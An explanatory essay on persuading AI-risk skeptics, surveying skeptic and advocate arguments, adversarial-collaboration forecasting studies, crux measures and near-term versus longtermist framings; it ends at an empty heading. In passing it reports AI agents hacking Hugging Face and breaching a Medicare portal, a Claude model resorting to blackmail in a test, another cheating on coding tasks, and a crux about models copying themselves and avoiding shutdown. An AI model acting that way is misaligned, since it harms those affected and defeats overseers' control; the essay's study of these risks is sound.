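# Persuading AI-risk skeptics: abstract arguments, concrete premises and the evidence on what works

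## The dispute and the people to be persuaded

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People who take this risk seriously want governments and AI companies to act on it. To get that action, they have to persuade many AI-risk skeptics, who think a catastrophe from advanced AI is very unlikely, distant, or a poor guide to policy today. The skeptics include some of the scientists who built the technology.

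The case for worry is that companies are building increasingly capable AI systems that pursue goals with little human direction, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that those goals are the ones developers or users intended. Researchers call a mismatch between the two misalignment. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeded humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could reach its goals even if humans resisted. If those goals were bad for people, people would lose control of their future and perhaps be killed.

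AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, lists this argument with nine others and gives objections to each. Some of the ten don't depend on AI going rogue. One is that certain technologies would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and AI will speed up their development and make them available to more people. On this argument, AI is dangerous even when it does exactly what its users ask, so refuting the argument about goals doesn't refute this one.

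### How advocates have made the case in public

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at all such tasks could design an even better machine and set off an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects Good's idea with today's talk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that improves AI.

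Books brought the argument to a wider readership. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the problem of capable machines with the wrong goals in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, discussed another version, which holds that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so something that did both better than humans would dominate humans. AI Impacts replies that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Both books' arguments are abstract because they rest on general theory and several steps of inference. Other abstract arguments rest on contested moral philosophy such as longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it.

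On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures from executives, researchers and engineers on the day of release. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

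The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Keeping the statement to one sentence helped, because signatories did not have to agree on the mechanism, the date or the odds. But it also means that skeptics cannot learn from the statement how extinction would happen. Any persuasive force it has comes from the names of its signatories and from its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which nearly everyone already accepts deserve a government's attention. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used the pandemic comparison in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), recalling that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.

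Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the full argument in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and told much of it through stories. One of the book's three parts is about a fictional AI named Sable. The chapter on misalignment includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth. Most of the real incidents they cite for their central thesis are in an online appendix.

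Authors then had real events to cite. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that employees of the leading companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within weeks, according to Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, such alarm had become the dominant discourse.

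### What the skeptics reject

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, does not think current AI is capable enough to threaten anyone's control of the world. His technical reason is that a system needs a model that predicts the results of its actions in order to plan, and that training on huge amounts of text will not produce one. In remarks reported by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet that large language models will reach human-level intelligence. In Seoul in October, he argued more broadly that current AI reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. He also said that no superhuman system will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually across many fields.

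Making an exception for mathematics and software is a large concession, since AI research relies mostly on those skills. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. That result contradicts the claim that these systems cannot produce new knowledge. LeCun's claims about the physical world and gradual progress are more defensible.

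The psychologist Steven Pinker has a related objection. He grants that AI has real dangers but suggests, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that the argument needs only that trend to continue past the human level. This answers Pinker's first point, but his second, that experiments take time however clever the experimenter, is harder to dismiss.

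Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a similar doubt, in his case about speed. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he discusses the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI by using a fixed stock of computer chips more and more efficiently, until years of progress fit into months. He gives it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the present evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. His opponent Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. Whether the loop will happen is a crux between them, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. But even at 10%, Erdil is not dismissing the possibility of such a drastic change, and the two men agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

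Erdil is also among the skeptics who accept that machines may become very powerful but deny that they will have murderous goals. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution gave humans tastes nobody would have predicted from its one criterion, reproductive success, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems equally strange preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what ends up in a brain, while gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, who will very probably come to consider lending at interest immoral if everyone around them does.

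Barnett and colleagues also object to how the theory treats evidence. Millions of people use AI systems every day, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill humanity. If friendly behaviour doesn't count as evidence of friendliness, they argue, no observation could ever refute the theory, just as one can always suspect that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of misbehaviour, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are rare, and are human vices rather than alien ones. Their demand for testable predictions is fair, but their answer about vices is less reassuring, since a very powerful system with ordinary human vices would still be dangerous. They would say that developers will find and correct such vices in weaker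 systems first, as engineers did with faults in cars and planes. How reassuring their answer is depends largely on whether that is true.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to cope with AI. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy and society over decades. Institutions can be slow to change their technology; American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come when people put it to use. A laboratory result affects the world only through products, habits, laws and institutions, and people can intervene at each of these points. They also think that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, through limits outside the system that it cannot remove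 by improving its own design. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good.

The Hugging Face break-in is hard to reconcile with the claim that risk arrives with use, because by LeCun's account those agents should have been inside sandboxes, sealed environments that keep a program away from the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow for an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In a separate note, Narayanan says that people could lose control of AI if the loop closes fully, with no human bottleneck left in it, and that such a loop is a better target for regulation than computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably object to the name "AI skeptics", since they expect AI to bring great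 change and are skeptical only of catastrophe as a basis for policy.

Other critics argue about priorities. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, sees AI's problems multiplying but no "digital demon" among them. The best argument for this position is that attention and legislative time are scarce, while the people AI already harms are real and can be counted. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, goes further and blames the AI laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" for making ordinary dangers worse. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, harmless as a side topic but very harmful once it dominates public debate. Someone who thinks this way may not care whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%, so a better estimate may not persuade them. The Center for AI Safety conceded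 in its 2023 press release that the harms people already feel need attention. The two priorities conflict when their remedies compete for money or time, but some remedies, such as sandboxes that do not leak, would serve both.

Finally, some people distrust those who warn about AI risk. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that many who work in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Salvaggio gives the best grounds for suspicion. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly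 because AI helped with code. Anthropic withheld the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders had to take on trust a claim that made the company look good two weeks before its shares were due to begin trading.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge that AI risk is a marketing plot with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Alexander adds that the heads of the companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This answers the charge well, but it is a poor reply to Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*. Lambert grants that the fear is sincere but thinks the competitive culture of the San Francisco laboratories amplifies it, so that the step from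 real incidents to extinction "feels very religious". The motives behind a warning also don't settle whether it is true. The survey doesn't settle that either; AI Impacts notes that most such groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting.

### Three meanings of "concrete"

Advocates often tell one another to be more concrete, which can mean any of three things. The first is citing observed evidence, meaning what an AI system has done in a test or in use, instead of what theory predicts. The second is talking about near-term harm, such as lost jobs or damage to children, instead of a distant catastrophe. The third is arguing from shared premises, which the listener already accepts, instead of ones the listener must first be taught. An argument can have any one of these qualities without the others.

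An AI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in 2026. Nobody disputes this, so an advocate who cites the breach is citing observed evidence. But to argue from the breach to human extinction, the advocate still needs a theory about what goals more capable agents will have, and the listener may not hold that theory. Korman concludes from the same breach that the real danger from AI is mundane.

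Election manipulation shows the opposite combination. It is a near-term harm that any voter can picture, but the warnings about it still rested on a forecast. For a while, many people predicted that AI would bring it about very soon. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, list it among the predicted dangers that had not materialised by September 2025.

The headline of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues from shared premises. A reader who already distrusts large corporations doesn't need to understand machine goals to accept that private companies should not risk everyone's life. But the catastrophe in the headline is as remote as any in Bostrom's work, and the principle would hold even if no AI system had ever misbehaved.

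The story of Sable is vivid, with a named character and a plot that make it easy to remember, but it describes nothing that a real system did, and its ending depends on the premises that skeptics dispute. Barnett and colleagues read it and asked for data. They wanted observed evidence about the goals of AI systems, so statistics on job losses would not have satisfied them either.

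## Finding the premise a skeptic rejects

Barnett and colleagues said in print what evidence they wanted. Most skeptics have not, so an advocate has to ask them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tried this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, but most of the detail is in their longer 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

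### Eight weeks of argument

The study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. They estimated the probability of disasters from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers, including Alexander, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the case for AI risk before and had too little time to absorb it.

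For the follow-up, the researchers chose fewer people, who disagreed more sharply, and asked each for more time. The 11 skeptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The researchers began recruiting them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views and look for cruxes.

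The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who was only correcting a typing error.

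People in other adversarial collaborations have changed their minds more, though not dramatically. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars who took part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. All 29 had finished their projects, so the figures leave out any collaboration that broke down. Some of them also had new experiments of their own to discuss, whereas no one could test forecasts about 2100 by experiment.

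### Four explanations for the deadlock

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations, the simplest being that the two groups did not understand each other. At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. For the skeptical side, the concerned participants gave much the same arguments as the skeptics did: extinction needs many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the theory has few real examples behind it. The skeptics described the concerned participants' arguments about as well. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that a thousand hours of discussion would have brought agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

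This is good evidence that the skeptics had heard the case for worry, but weaker evidence that they had fully understood it, since people can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Only the skeptics had assigned reading and question sessions with outside experts, and they spent more than twice as many hours as the worried group. The study is therefore a better test of whether hearing the other side's arguments persuades skeptics than of whether it reassures the worried.

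Different expectations about what would happen by 2030 explained little of the groups' disagreement. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer to even the best question they could find would close only about one percentage point of the gap. Karger was sorriest to give up the idea that short-term expectations divided the groups, because events would then have settled much of the dispute within a few years.

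Expectations about the longer run explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outdo humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. But the groups differed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic 2450.

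The skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. The last few important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and physical skill may lag behind mental skill. Society may also decide not to deploy a powerful system, or may find it too expensive. Rodriguez concluded from the thousand-year figures that both groups should want many of the same precautions. That is true of precautions that take a very long time to develop, but someone who expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who will know far more.

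The definition of catastrophe also matters. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the report, one reader objected that extinction may be five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes, so people who debate only extinction overlook much of what they agree on. The objection is fair, but the definition explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median skeptic's estimate rose to 1% and the median concerned participant's to 32%.

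The remaining explanation was that the groups reason differently about any unfamiliar danger. Skeptics tended to list the steps needed for extinction and multiply their probabilities, while several concerned participants did the same with the steps needed for survival. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives a probability of extinction of about 3% and the second gives about 97%. The groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species hundreds of thousands of years old or that this species would survive alongside something smarter.

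Skeptics also put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. One of them, under the alias Blake, said that "reality usually overwhelms theory". But skeptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous capability would raise their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

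The researchers also asked about four peer-reviewed examples of AI models seeking things like resources or self-preservation as a means to some other goal. These would not change the median person's view in either group. One concerned participant thought such behaviour was not very difficult to demonstrate. Published examples of a worrying tendency did not satisfy skeptics, who wanted to see a system that could do damage.

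### What a crux is worth

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of them about events by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

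They could do so because the two possible futures have to average out to the person's present estimate. Call the catastrophe U and the crux event C. Then:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

In the report's worked example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. This person gives a crux event a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, these average to 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% also gives a crux event a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't, which averages to about 1%. The concerned participant's estimate would fall and the skeptic's would rise because these are two different cruxes, each typical of the best that one side could find for itself.

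Rosenberg and colleagues define a question's value of information as how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. A shocking answer that almost certainly won't come is therefore worth little. They measure the change on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. If p is the new estimate and q the old one, the size of the change is:

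D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average of D for the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. The researchers divide this by the value of asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, the crux has about 5% of the oracle's value for the concerned participant and about 9.5% for the skeptic.

Many popular talking points turned out to have almost no value. The table lists some of the questions from Rosenberg and colleagues. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows won't necessarily average out.

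| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.78% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.67% |
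| Superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.39% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.75% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

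The answer to the mathematics question is now yes, because OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list. The skeptics had thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned group had, and had said it would barely affect their view of the risk. The result is evidence against LeCun's view, but for skeptics like these it only supports a premise they never rejected.

Each group also cared most about its own authorities. If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is less about following the crowd than about inferring that people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something important if they change their minds.

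### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The 5% that the researchers quote for their best crux is a share of the gap between two people's risk estimates, unlike the 5% of an oracle in the worked example. They call this measure the value of discrimination and calculated it for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The METR question scored best. In the median pair, Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.

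Yael would go up to 30.5% if METR found the dangerous abilities and down to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake would stay close to 0.2% in either case, so the gap between them would widen to about 30.3 points if METR found the abilities and shrink to about 19.2 if it didn't. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find them and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35% on their logarithmic scale.

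Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if nothing alarming turns up by 2030. The skeptics contribute little, partly because their estimates start so low. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 1%, since a 10% chance of being at 1% already averages out to 0.1%. The skeptics also thought the METR finding very unlikely, and 2030 is a long way from 2100.

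The 5% figure reflects what participants expected in 2023, when the median skeptic gave the finding a 1% chance. It isn't a limit on how far evidence can move people, and the change can be large if the finding does occur. But even a tenfold increase would only raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, so one demonstration is unlikely to bring such a person to 25%.

The conditional estimates are also shaky. The researchers asked one question twice, about the risk after two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% when they spent about ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent about an hour. No one knows how accurate people are at forecasts of this kind, and 22 hand-picked people cannot represent all skeptics. The researchers learned what skeptics say would persuade them, but didn't test whether it does by showing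 different arguments to different groups and comparing the effects.

It is unclear whether the METR crux has come true. For it to come true, METR or a project with similar aims must conclude that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The evaluators must show this in the real world or in a close simulation by the end of 2030. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is not enough, because agents that can hack a company may still be unable to copy themselves or resist a shutdown.

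### What forecasters have learned since

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

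The tournament data don't show that people who were so wrong about AI's progress are also wrong about its dangers. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the researchers found no link between a person's accuracy and their view of existential risk. The skeptics' habit of expecting slow change also did well in general, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Skeptics who were surprised by AI's progress have a reason to expect faster progress from now on, but they may still doubt that AI will acquire murderous goals or that it could kill everyone.

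Superforecasters do seem to have revised their expectations. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, using a scale of technological impact on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Superforecasters now also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years sooner than the experts do.

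The panel cannot show what caused these changes, and a large impact need not be a harmful one. The next wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is a better source on risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. So people who think extinction very unlikely may already expect an AI disaster on this scale, in which case an advocate doesn't need to argue for one.

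The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The speed of progress over the next few years is therefore an important crux for these experts, although economic growth, a common stand-in for it, was useless as a crux in 2023. Panel members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. They gave these answers before the Hugging Face break-in, so their views may have changed.

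### Disagreements in public interviews

Few advocates can spend eight weeks with a skeptic, but many skeptics have explained their views at length in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for cruxes in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. The latest version, from September 2026, covers 493 episodes. The researchers used language models to break each guest's reasoning into five kinds of premises: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for where the arguments behind them contradicted each other. If settling one disagreement would also remove another, they counted only the first as a root disagreement.

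Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots and forecasts 25.7%. Values made up only 11.1%, and current facts 19.0%, though current facts were 38.6% of the premises. On the podcast at least, optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly want the same things and accept the same facts about today's AI. More facts about today's AI will therefore help only if they bear on a disputed forecast or causal claim.

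LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently, both treat extinction as unacceptable, for example. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one. LeCun also argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that there is no second try after extinction. Four of their other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on how gradual progress will be, so an advocate talking to LeCun should start with that question.

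The method has weaknesses. People on a podcast don't give all their reasons, and the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection. Two human reviewers checked the extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the comparison between speakers. None of the five kinds of premise covers how far to trust a long theoretical argument, so Koçak and colleagues could have missed this difference, which was one of the deepest in the 2023 study.

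They also found cruxes in the debates about near-term harm. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the labour market will correct itself and whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent policy. In the debate about AI companions, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute evidence that they reduce loneliness, but doubted that comfort from a machine is as good as comfort from a person. An advocate who moves from extinction to jobs or companionship therefore replaces one set of disputed premises with another, and in the debate about companions more of the disagreement is about values.

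### Questions for the skeptic and the advocate

Before choosing an argument, an advocate can ask the skeptic a few things.

- What do you expect to happen instead? Some skeptics in the 2023 study thought that AI would remain a tool. Others thought that people and other AI systems would keep it in check, that humans would gradually merge with it, or that civilisation would collapse and recover. Each of these rejects a different premise.
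- How bad, and by when? "Extinction by 2100" and "a disaster this century" can get very different answers from the same person.
- Do you reject the risk or the policy? One skeptic in the study said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Such a person may support action without changing their estimate at all. Others resist the problem because they dislike the proposed remedy.
- What event would change your mind, how likely is it, and in which direction would it move you? The direction is not always obvious. The 2023 participants also considered a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070. Ten thought that it would raise the risk, eight that it would lower it, and four that it would make no difference.
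- Whose change of mind would you take seriously? A survey of AI researchers may impress one skeptic and mean nothing to another.

Advocates should answer the same questions about themselves, preferably in writing and before the conversation. The concerned participants in 2023 could do this. Their median estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in principle, and to 10% if corporate investment in AI dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level. They did not always predict their own reactions correctly. They often expected new policies to make little difference, but several later lowered their estimates because governments had started paying attention. An advocate who writes down the probability of each such event, and the risk with and without it, can check that the weighted average for each event matches the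 estimate they defend in public. They can also show the figures to the skeptic, who may know of evidence that one of the events has already happened.

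## Making the case without appeals to the far future

Some skeptics never consider the probability of catastrophe because the advocate opens with a moral premise they reject. For years, effective altruists often introduced existential risk through longtermism, appealing to the interests of people who may live thousands of years from now. In 2022, several members of the movement argued that advocates should instead talk about people alive today.

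### The longtermist argument

The longtermist argument depends on how many people may live in the future. About 8 billion people are alive now. If humanity survives, trillions more may follow, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Among people alive today, it saves 8,000 expected lives (8 billion multiplied by one in a million). If ten trillion people would live in the future without extinction, it saves another ten million expected lives. Nearly all of the project's value then comes from saving the lives of people who do not exist yet.

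To accept this, a listener has to give those future people the same weight as present ones. Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that we shouldn't, because caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. Most objectors are blunter. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* quotes a man called Josh: "What matters to me is kids going hungry today, not hypothetical future people." He seemed to change his mind after hearing a counterexample, so it may be possible to persuade skeptics of the premise, but it takes work.

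To accept an appeal to the far future, the listener must also be willing to act on a one-in-a-million chance because the potential benefit is so large, and many people distrust such arguments. The listener also needs some confidence about distant effects. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about ten more centuries, so surviving AI this century would secure far fewer than trillions of lives.

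The argument needs all of these premises, so rejecting one is enough to defeat it, though that doesn't show that AI is safe. Someone who has heard only this argument and doesn't care about the far future has no reason left to worry about AI. Critics can also attack the philosophy without discussing AI. Torres, for instance, ties longtermism to total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being. *Response to Torres the case against longtermism* answers that philosophers have reformulated longtermism so that it doesn't need that view, and Floris (2026) argues that the main longtermist concerns survive even if distant future people are not our moral equals. Both replies may well be right, but the advocate still has to defend a moral theory to someone who wanted to discuss AI.

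### A risk within one lifetime

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, proposed a shorter case in 2022. It needs only the claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that engineered disease has at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda did not really consider himself a longtermist and thought this made almost no difference to what he should work on. In his view, newcomers will tolerate only so many strange ideas, so advocates should focus on the claim about AI. The remaining moral premise is modest, since even people who have never heard of expected value want bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand.

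Alexander (2022) made much the same case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He cited a forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and concluded that for anyone under about 50, misaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought this framing also draws better objections, because people ask whether the danger is really so high instead of whether anyone can affect the year 30,000.

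Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the near future rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice that donors don't face, between rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only present people would value them equally, while a longtermist would prefer the chance to prevent the war.

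Claire Zabel, who ran a grant programme at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to recruitment in a memo written in July 2022 and published the following June. She imagined people in her field waking up with no memories and then learning that existential risks might be close, and she doubted that they would choose a philosophy of the far future as the best way to find help. She suspected that the philosophy was putting off capable people, and that the word "longtermism" misleadingly suggested a remote problem. But she admitted that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had come in through existential risk alone. That is weak evidence against her proposal, since recruiters had mostly been using the philosophy, which naturally brought in people who liked philosophy.

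### Whether recruits would stay

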